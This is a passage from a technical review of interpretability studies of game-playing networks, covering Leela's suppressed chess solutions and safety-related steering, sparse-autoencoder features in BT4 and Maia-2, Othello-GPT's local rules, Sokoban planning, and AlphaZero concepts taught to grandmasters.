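Both studies left out or gave little attention to puzzles that the network fails. Sandmann and colleagues studied these failures directly, beginning with which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They switched off what the later layers add and passed the remaining activations to the part of the network that produces the policy. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a probability for every move at every layer.

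That part of the network learned to read the last layer, so it may miss information that earlier layers store in another form. Its readings of those layers are still meaningful. When the researchers let the layers play against each other, their Elo ratings rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (They number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) Training a separate reader for each layer might be more accurate, but the usual kind learns to reproduce the final output, so it would tend to hide any disagreement between an earlier layer and that output.

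In many puzzles, an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. One example is a mate in two where Black's queen has to capture on f1 with check.

| Reading | Queen takes f1 (%) | Queen takes h2 (%) | Queen to c8 (%) | Queen to d7 (%) | Rook to d7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 6 | 47.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
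| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 0.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 13.3 |

After layer 0, the network favors captures but has not found the mate. Black's four possible queen captures share 98 percent of the probability, and although the winning one is already the favorite, the other three lose. At layer 12, which contains the head L12H12, the winning capture rises from 60 to 88 percent, while the capture on h2 falls almost to zero. The last two layers reverse this, and the final output gives the highest probability to moving the queen back to c8, which Stockfish scores as almost five pawns worse for Black than an equal position.

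The look-ahead still affects this output. When Sandmann and colleagues set the single L12H12 weight to zero, the probability of the winning move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so part of the network had been raising the probability of the mating line. Someone who saw only the move to c8 would say that the network had missed the mate, which describes the result well but leaves out this effect.

### Thousands of lost solutions

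To study many such cases, Sandmann and colleagues applied filters like those of Jenner's team and kept puzzles in which the network ranked the winning move first at some earlier layer but not in its output. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent in the position where that move arises, which means it can finish the combination once someone has started it. They found 8,648 of these puzzles, and another 23,601 that met the same basic criteria and that the network solved.

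Among the puzzles with lost solutions, 87.3 percent have a winning line that involves a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the winning moves give check. In 68.3 percent of these puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead.

In 97.0 percent of the puzzles, the network's value output gives a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network prefers. But these evaluations come from separate runs of the network on the positions after each move. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gives an average winning probability of 21.6 percent, compared with 75.6 percent after the right move. It is therefore misleading to say that the network knew the move was winning and played another, because on average its value output indicates a likely win only after the move has been made.

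Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three look-ahead tests. Patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero still lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The probes found the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Some of the effects were smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the winning move's probability was lower to begin with.

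These results show that look-ahead is present, but not that it put the right move first at the earlier layer. Early layers favor captures and checks, and most solutions are captures or checks, so some right moves could have come first by luck. The researchers examined 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still the favorite at layer 13. When they set the L12H12 weight to zero, the right move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 5.8 percent when they instead set the head's strongest other weight to zero. A head in layer 13 partly does the same job, and when they set the corresponding weights in both heads to zero, the figure rose to 44.4 percent.

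The true share is probably higher, because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, for more than half of these puzzles, nobody has shown that the right move depended on look-ahead rather than a general preference for forcing moves. The claim that the network solved the puzzle and then rejected the solution is well supported for a large minority of the puzzles and only plausible for the rest.

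Inferring a decision from a mechanism can fail even when the mechanism is well supported. Jenner's team identified a real mechanism, and their account of it also holds in these puzzles. But a reader who knew only that account would expect the network to play the combination, and it doesn't. So "it saw the combination" can be true of a computation inside the network but false as an account of how it chose its move. This difference didn't show up in the earlier study, which included only solved puzzles, where the computation and the move always agreed.

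### A shift towards safe moves

The network often overrides the solution at the very end. A transformer layer first exchanges information between squares through its attention heads and then processes each square separately. In 63.4 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the right move was still the favorite after the last exchange, so the network lost it in the final processing step.

Since quiet moves so often replaced sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used four of Stockfish's handcrafted scores: the safety of the player's own king, the weakness of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes the score, Δc(m). They then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability π(m) that a layer gives the move:

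preference = sum over all moves of π(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose that a sacrifice lowers the score for the player's own king by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70 percent and the quiet move 30 percent has a preference of −11. A layer that gives the sacrifice 20 percent and the quiet move 80 percent has a preference of +4.

The researchers calculated these averages for 10,000 positions from games between computer programs. Early and middle layers tended to favor moves that create threats and expose the opposing king. Later layers moved towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. So far, the description "the late layers prefer safety" fits the moves each layer favors, but it doesn't show whether that preference causes the network to lose the winning moves.

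### Steering against safety

To test the cause, Sandmann and colleagues used steering, which adds the same change to a network's activations in every position. For each score and each layer, they calculated which direction of change would most increase the final policy's preference for that score. They averaged the directions over all 64 squares and 10,000 ordinary positions, none of them from the puzzles. The result is a single list of 768 numbers, v, scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations h of every square to

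h′ = h + α · L · v

where L is the average length of h at that layer and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the network away from the preference.

The best setting, at layer 13 with α = −0.5, reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats. The researchers tested it on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles and on the collection of lost solutions.

| Result of steering | Figure |
|---|---|
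| General puzzles solved without steering | 88.6% |
| General puzzles solved with steering | 92.4% |
| Puzzles newly solved | 519 |
| Puzzles solved before but not with steering | 129 |
| Recovered among general puzzles that only an earlier layer had solved | 62.4% |
| Recovered among general puzzles that no layer had solved | 34.4% |
| Recovered in the collection of lost solutions | 71.7% |

The 71.7 percent figure comes from a collection that contains only puzzles the network fails, so steering could not make the result worse. The figure is still impressive, and the researchers did not use that collection to choose the setting. On the general collection, which gives a more balanced picture, steering gained about four puzzles for each one it spoiled, and it spoiled about 1.5 percent of those the network had previously solved.

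Any disturbance might shake a network out of a wrong answer, so the researchers also tried 50 random directions, choosing the strength in the same way. These did much less well than steering against threats, which rules out disturbance in general as the explanation. Other meaningful directions might work too, since several of Stockfish's other scores also beat the random directions, though by less. When the researchers used half of the puzzles to select the best score, layer and strength, they selected one of the four safety scores in all 200 random splits.

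A more specific worry is that "less safety" may just mean "more captures and checks", which would help on almost any collection of puzzles. In 98.3 percent of the lost solutions, the first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each score identifies such moves and found that scores that identify them better tended to steer better. Three of the four safety scores worked better than this relationship predicts, but the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. That score is the closest to the everyday meaning of safety, so we might expect it to work best if the network had a single quantity for safety.

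Steering solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it does more than release solutions that the last layers suppress. It also makes aggressive moves more likely, which often helps in puzzles. But it recovered a much larger share of the solutions that earlier layers had found and later ones lost, as we would expect if suppression were an important part of the problem.

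Steering much earlier in the network supports this. When the researchers increased the emphasis on the opponent's weak king at layer 2, the network recovered 240 lost solutions in the general collection. In these puzzles, the probability of the right move changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the final layer. So the early change seems mainly to have weakened the late override rather than helped the network find a better solution. It spoiled 186 puzzles, slightly more than the best setting did.

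The experiment is good evidence that a preference related to safety causes many of the losses. It is weaker evidence that the network encodes safety as people understand it. The researchers calculated which change in the activations would alter the moves as measured by Stockfish's formula, rather than looking for an encoding of safety. That calculation could produce a direction for almost any property of a move, such as landing on a light square, whether or not the network represents it. Sandmann and colleagues call the Stockfish scores proxies and say that they don't have a precise description of how the network implements the preference. They used the human concept to find a change that worked, but what they changed in the network may not match that concept.

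It is also unclear whether a less cautious network would play better. In a puzzle, one unusual move wins, and that move is often a sacrifice. But most sacrifices in ordinary games fail, so caution may prevent mistakes far more often than it makes the network miss a win.

### What the search would have taught

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network avoids these sacrifices because its policy learned to imitate a search that also avoids them. They ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the lost puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the right move, and it visited that move most often in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to favor the right move.

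The puzzle positions probably never came up in training. A network trained on ordinary games can improve its average forecast by giving sacrifices a low probability, and this habit carries over to the rare positions where a sacrifice wins. "It plays safe because safety wins games" may therefore be a fair account of how the habit arose, even though the habit is a mistake in these puzzles. In 77.5 percent of the lost puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search's result than the final output was.

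The search can also correct the mistake during a game. With enough visits, the full program found the lost solutions, but it needed more visits with the final policy than with the policy from layer 13. On puzzles that the network already solved, the final policy guided the search better.

In the queen puzzle, the search can correct the policy's ranking within a few visits. The policy ranks the winning capture fourth, and the value output gives a winning chance of at most 0.3 percent after each of the three moves above it. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, with the constant at 1.5 and untried moves counted as 0, the search would try each of those moves once and reach the capture on its fourth visit. The value output then gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning, so the next visits would also go to the capture. Leela treats untried moves differently, which could delay this slightly. The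 full program would play the mate, and a commentator could correctly say that it saw the combination. But the search would have found it by trying the capture and evaluating the result, after the network's own look-ahead had failed to decide the move.

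## Explanations built from the network's own features

Probes and the steering directions of Sandmann and colleagues start from a concept that people chose before they looked inside the network. Several recent studies instead extract patterns that recur in a network's activations, without using any chess terms, and only then examine whether people can name them.

### Splitting activations into features

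A single activation is usually hard to name. Networks seem to keep track of more things than they have activations, so one activation often helps to encode many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature values h₁, h₂ and so on, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from fixed patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, one for each feature:

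x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + b

Training looks for the patterns and feature values that make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features whose value isn't zero)

as small as possible. The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how much the reconstruction loses, and λ is the price of using a feature. If λ is 0.1, a feature that reduces the squared error from 0.50 to 0.35 is worth its price, but one that reduces it further to 0.30 isn't.

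Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained autoencoders of this kind on Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves. The autoencoders split 1,024 activations into 16,384 possible features. Nothing in the formula refers to chess. Researchers usually add human labels afterwards, by looking at the positions that activate a feature most strongly and suggesting a name. Jiao and colleagues also used labels earlier, when they trained many versions and kept the one whose features best matched 93 labeled chess concepts. They did this because a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. The choice is sensible, but it means human concepts influenced which features they found.

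A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A sparse replacement layer imitates a step of the computation. It receives the same input as the original step and predicts the output from a small number of features. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained replacements for all 15 layers of BT4, a larger Leela network than the one in the look-ahead studies. Each layer needs two replacements, one for the attention step and one for the step that processes each square separately. To limit the number of features, the researchers keep the 30 largest values on each square and set the rest to zero, rather than penalizing each feature.

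For the attention step, the value of a feature on square i is a sum of contributions from all 64 squares:

zᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢ₆₄v₆₄

Here vⱼ is a number that the feature reads from square j, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight given to that number at square i. Researchers can therefore see which squares a feature's value came from. If a feature is active on h7, for example, nearly all of its value there may come from a bishop on d3.

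For each feature, three chess players rated how consistent its activating positions were on a scale from 1 to 5. Features of the square-by-square step averaged 4.15 and those of the attention step 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even a consistent feature can get the wrong label. Lin and colleagues test a label by writing it as a rule about the board, then measuring precision, the share of squares with the feature active that satisfy the rule, and recall, the share of squares satisfying the rule that have the feature active. Recall is low if the label is broader than the feature, because the rule also holds on many squares where the feature is inactive. Precision is low if the label is narrower.

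| Label | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100 | 100 |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100 | 61.3 |
| Squares of the same color as the player's king | 100 | 8.6 |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0 | 1.7 |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5 | 75.2 |

The feature labeled as a starting square is active on fewer than 2% of starting squares, so it probably marks a narrower kind of move that nobody has identified. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to splitting, in which the dictionary has several specialized features for what people describe with one word. Removing this feature to hide a move's starting square from the network would usually change nothing.

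The last label in the table refers to mate, but Lin and colleagues tested it with a broader rule, for squares where the queen or rook can give check. Every mating square is also a checking square, so a rule for mate would have a precision of at most 64.5 percent. More than a third of the feature's activations therefore don't fit its name, though some of these may be too weak to affect the network much.

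The study lists such tests for 21 of the about 490,000 features across all the replacement layers. The researchers say that some of the others remain hard to interpret, and that language models can't yet label features reliably.

### Tracing a mate that Leela doesn't prefer

To explain a move, Lin and colleagues build what they call a reasoning pathway.

1. List the features that are active in the position.
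2. Subtract one feature's contribution from Leela's activations, let the rest of the network run normally, and record the change in the move's probability. Repeat this for every active feature and keep the 200 with the largest effects.
3. Subtract each of these again and record how the later ones change. Draw an arrow wherever a later feature changes by more than a tenth of its value.
4. Group features that seem to do the same thing, and name the groups.

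The subtraction takes place in the original network, so the recorded effects are effects on Leela itself and not on a simplified copy.

In the main case study, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it assigns the mate a probability of only 28.8 percent. A pawn capture on g7 gets slightly more, at 35.8 percent, and another queen capture gets 26.1 percent.

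The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut that connection in all three, the probability of the mate fell to 23.4 percent. They suggest the fall is small because similar features can do the same job. When they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, the probability fell to 0.7 percent. But subtracting more than a feature contributes may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, so the fall to 23.4 percent is safer evidence.

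Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if a black knight on g7 weren't blocking it. A feature labeled "opponent's rook coverage" is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's value from g7 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 percent, and later features related to queen attacks weakened or disappeared. They conclude that the network takes the rook's defense into account.

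That conclusion depends on the feature's label. The published rule for testing the label mentions an opposing knight, which may be a misprint. If it isn't, the feature may respond only to knights that a rook defends, and would then be inactive on h7 because a pawn stands there. The intervention would still show that the feature can suppress the mate, but the feature's inactivity on h7 wouldn't mean that the network had computed that the pawn was undefended.

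The strongest result concerns White's own pawn on g2. When the researchers took it off the board, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7 percent. Leaving the pawn there but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 percent. The network clearly uses this feature, and the label "own pawn" fits it perfectly in the tests.

The reason the pawn matters is less clear. Lin and colleagues argue that it protects the queen on h3, which makes the network overvalue its defensive position and leads to "strategic complacency". They tested two steps of this account. Pushing against a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for rook threats to the knight's square lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but removing the pawn feature raises the probability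 of the mate by 62 points. Most of that effect has no tested explanation yet, and people could describe it in several ways besides complacency.

### Separate features for separate moves

A commentator might say that Leela considers several moves at once. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05 percent of their combined distinct features, or about 13 features. The overlap was 1.63 percent, or about three features, when the network strongly preferred one move, and 13.7 percent, or about 24 features, when both moves started from the same square. For randomly chosen features, it was 0.17 percent.

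Features for the same move also affected each other much more than they affected features for the other move. In positions with a strong favorite, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1 percent and later features for the other move by an average of 1.8 percent.

This is good evidence that the network works on its candidate moves largely in parallel, but not that it compares them. Like the Leela network in the look-ahead studies, BT4 scores a move from its starting and landing squares, so we would expect different moves to rely on different features. Part of the higher overlap in close decisions may also be arithmetic. When two moves share most of the probability, a feature that lowers one move's probability tends to raise the other's, so it counts as influential for both.

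The pathways leave out much of the computation. Each replacement reproduces more than 60 percent of the variance in the output of the step it imitates, so in the worst cases it could miss almost 40 percent. Lin and colleagues give these figures for one step at a time and don't say how well the network would play with all 30 steps replaced, when errors could build up from layer to layer. The pathway then keeps only 200 of a position's 57,600 active feature values (30 features on each of 64 squares in each of 30 steps).

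The interventions support the claim that Leela uses particular features in particular positions, such as the one for its own pawn. The pathways show parts of how Leela chooses one move, but nobody could use them to calculate what it will play next.

### Encoded threats and weak play

Chess players often explain a beginner's blunder by saying that the beginner didn't see the threat. The chess network Maia-2 can imitate such blunders because its input includes the players' ratings, in eleven bands from under 1100 to 2000 and above. The same weights predict a beginner's move or a strong player's move, depending on the ratings it is given. Jiao and colleagues asked whether the network encodes fewer chess concepts when it plays badly.

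They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but switches to the best move as the rating rises. They then trained probes for 172 concepts, including forks, pins and whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest.

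So "it didn't see the threat" describes the low-rated play but is misleading about what the network encodes. The encoding is stable across ratings partly because of Maia-2's design. The network first processes the board without any information about the rating, and the rating then only adjusts how attention combines the results. A lower rating can therefore do little to erase a threat that an earlier stage has already encoded.

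The researchers next tried to recover the better moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, accuracy rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. It still reached 80.0 percent when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting.

This result is impressive, but it shows only that the best move can be decoded from the low-rated activations. The last layer is a linear rule, so retraining it to find the best move is much like training a probe with that move as its target. The result doesn't show whether the original network uses the concepts, because the researchers replaced the layer that would have used them.

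Steering is a more direct test of whether the network uses a feature. Jiao and colleagues amplified the features most closely associated with a concept, without changing any weights. Accuracy in the lowest ratings rose to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for random features. The researchers also checked whether the chosen move addressed the concept, for example by defending a threatened piece or moving it away. On average, the share of moves that failed to do so fell from 93.7 to 48.6 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that the features influence the choice in the way their labels imply. The comparison with random features can't rule out that some of the gain came from a more general push towards responding to threats.

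The rating's effect probably begins before the last layer. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a newer network that also takes a rating as input. He removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and averaged the depth of the heads that mattered, weighted by their effects. For knight moves that fork king and queen, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. It also moved deeper, though less so, even for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose. A higher rating therefore seems to change how these networks process the position, as well as how they use the result to choose a move.

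### Steering with forks, pins and skewers

Researchers can also name a direction in a network's activations after the examples they used to find it. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, calculated directions for three tactics in a network that imitates chess players rated about 1500. A fork attacks two pieces at once. A pin stops a piece from moving because the move would expose a more valuable piece, and a skewer attacks a valuable piece that has to move and expose another behind it.

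They used 40 puzzles for each tactic and calculated

v = average of (G − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Here G is 1 if the move a solves the puzzle and 0 if it doesn't, b is a baseline that reduces random variation, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the activations that raises the move's probability fastest. Adding a multiple of v in every position makes solutions like those in the puzzles more likely.

On new puzzles, each direction raised the solution's average log probability by about 0.40 for its own tactic, which is equivalent to multiplying a typical probability by 1.5. With all three directions active, the average gain was 0.80, equivalent to multiplying it by 2.2.

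Poupart and colleagues conclude that the tactics are compatible and reinforce each other, but the same result casts doubt on the directions' labels. If each direction promoted only its own tactic, adding the pin direction would do little for fork puzzles. Instead, the gain on each tactic's puzzles was roughly one and a half times as large or more when the researchers added the directions for other tactics. The directions probably share a more general preference for tactical moves, which would make the label "fork" too narrow. The experiment shows that people can steer the network towards the solutions of fork puzzles, but it isn't evidence that the network has an encoding of forks.

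### Local rules in Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change color. Othello-GPT is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Given only the list of moves so far, it predicts which move might come next. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics* that researchers first found the state of the board in its activations. Editing this encoded board changed the predicted moves, so the description "it keeps track of the board" passes the test for a concept that the network uses.

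Jennifer Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that many neurons respond to specific local patterns that make a particular move legal, and they confirmed some of these roles with interventions. For example, a neuron might respond when the opponent has c3 and the player has d3, which makes b3 a legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such rules. It uses board positions from 6,000 games to fit a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to at most four questions about the position. If the predictions are accurate, the tree is a readable description of what the neuron responds to.

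These findings suggest that "it knows the rule for trapping discs" is a slightly inaccurate description of the network. A person learns one rule that applies in every direction and anywhere on the board, while the network seems to have many narrower rules that together produce mostly legal moves. The general rule fits the network's moves, but for the neurons that researchers have tested, the narrower rules are closer to how it chooses them.

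The encoded board also depends on the training games. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which a version of the network trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. Someone could have read a correct board from this version's activations and still wrongly assumed that the board alone determined its predictions.

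Cao and colleagues' experiments concern illegal moves. Othello-GPT gives these moves little probability, though this rises to about 7 percent near the end of the game. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke. The researchers also tried a detector that uses no labels and only measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 percent of the time, and about 75 percent when they applied it to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They leave causal tests for later, so these results support only the claim that legality can be decoded from the activations.

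### A plan in Sokoban

Researchers have come closest to stating a network's whole procedure in the case of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learned to play well by trial and reward, without a built-in model of what its moves do. It processes the board repeatedly before each move, and it solves more puzzles if it has to wait before moving.

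Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network plans. By their definition, a network that plans must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they were far more accurate than those of similar probes given the raw board.

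They then built levels with a short and a long route, and changed the network's activations to encode the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent. The network therefore uses the encoded routes. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker, mainly examples in which a decoded route changed after meeting an obstacle.

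Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. It has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that mark the future path of a box or of the player, mostly in one particular direction.

1. It activates squares next to boxes and targets in the channels for suitable directions.
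2. Fixed weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase a route that leads nowhere.
4. When two paths leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

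Interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier turns reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the weights between the competing directions left both routes active. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

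So "it plans" outlines the procedure, and the numbered steps fill in much of the detail. They also show that the path channels contain no measure of length, which corrects the natural description that the network prefers short routes. An observer would describe it that way because the network usually takes the shorter of two routes and its training penalized every extra step. The shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make the network take the longer one.

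Taufeeque and colleagues call their description partial because they couldn't find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. These 21 are among the 37 channels whose erasure reduced the network's success by about a tenth, so some of them may affect its play in ways nobody has yet described.

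## Finding concepts people lack and teaching them to grandmasters

Some parts of a network may be hard to describe because people have no concept that matches what they do. Probes can't find such a concept, and people who name features depend on the words they already know. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with two sets, human knowledge of chess (H) and the machine's knowledge (M). Some concepts, such as material, belong to both. The researchers tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that belong only to the machine (M − H) and teach them to people.

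Their best-known example of M − H is AlphaGo's move 37. But a surprising move may not come from a new concept, because a long search can also find such a move by trying out many options. The researchers therefore looked for something that recurs across positions. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that helps another player or program solve a new task. They also assume that the network encodes a concept as a direction in its activations, so a weighted sum of those activations, like a probe's, measures how strongly the concept is present in a position.

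### From search lines to a direction

The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The choice in such positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. The researchers then ran AlphaZero's search from each position and compared the line it selected with a weaker line from the same tree.

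Let z⁺ₜ be one layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of the weaker line. The direction v is the solution to this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …
such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line

The constraint requires the preferred line to have at least as much of the concept as the weaker line at every step. Minimising the sum makes most of the weights zero, as the penalty on a probe's weights does. When the point of a line is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

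Here is an invented case with three activations and two steps.

| Line and step | First activation | Second activation | Third activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, step 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Weaker, step 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred, step 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Weaker, step 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the second activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps. A list of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so suppose the preferred line also has to lead by at least 1. The smallest solution is then v = (0, 1, 0), which means the second activation alone represents the concept.

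Layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers searched, has thousands of activations, while a line has only a few steps, so many directions could separate one good line from one bad one. The researchers narrow the choice by adding weaker lines that branch off at later moves. Even so, v might fit only the position it came from, or it might encode something very general, such as "White stands well", which tends to be truer of the better line whatever makes that line better.

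Unlike most of the studies described so far, this one involves the full program, because the search decides which line is preferred. But the constraints only compare activations, so v may accompany AlphaZero's preferences without causing them. An intervention could test this. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, amplified directions inside the network, but only for concepts that people already had.

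### Selecting directions that are teachable and new

To remove useless directions, the researchers checked whether a weaker program could learn from them. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which are other positions whose preferred lines satisfy the same constraints. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in less than a fifth of the prototypes. It trained on some of them to bring its policy closer to the teacher's, and the researchers counted how often the two chose the same move in the rest.

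Students that trained on a concept's prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. But the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. The prototypes therefore taught something beyond the concept, perhaps because they are more instructive than average positions. In the human study, a similar effect would be easy to mistake for learning the concept.

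The selection for teachability removed 97.6 percent of the directions. The researchers then compared how well human games and AlphaZero's games could express those that remained. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the patterns from human games and a₁, a₂ and so on those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

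min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

Each term is the error left after the best reconstruction of v from k patterns. If the error is 0.40 with the human patterns and 0.25 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.15. The researchers kept a direction only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the directions still left. Of every 1,000 original directions, about 24 would pass the selection for teachability, and 17 or 18 would pass both selections.

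Schut and colleagues had some reason to expect that AlphaZero's games would contain more than grandmaster games. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmaster games. The raw input varied in about the same number for both (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's positions weren't simply more diverse.

The novelty score still measures how people play, not what they understand. Club players know that promoting a pawn to a bishop can avoid stalemate, though this rarely happens in a game. If AlphaZero did it in every tenth game, the idea could get a positive novelty score without being new to anyone.

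### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four grandmasters who took part, named in the preprint's acknowledgments, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world championship titles of some kind, and Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play for DeepMind. Each player worked on three or four concepts that no other player received.

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept and wrote down their thoughts.
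2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, shown as lines from its search.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again usually four for each.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. To protect the players' privacy, the researchers published the scores without names.

| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change (percentage points) |
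|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. They solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation but looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error over 13 concepts can't be below 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, though much less than the published figure suggests. The individual scores are weaker evidence,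 because a player who had learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance on every puzzle would solve at least two more in the second dozen than in the first about a quarter of the time.

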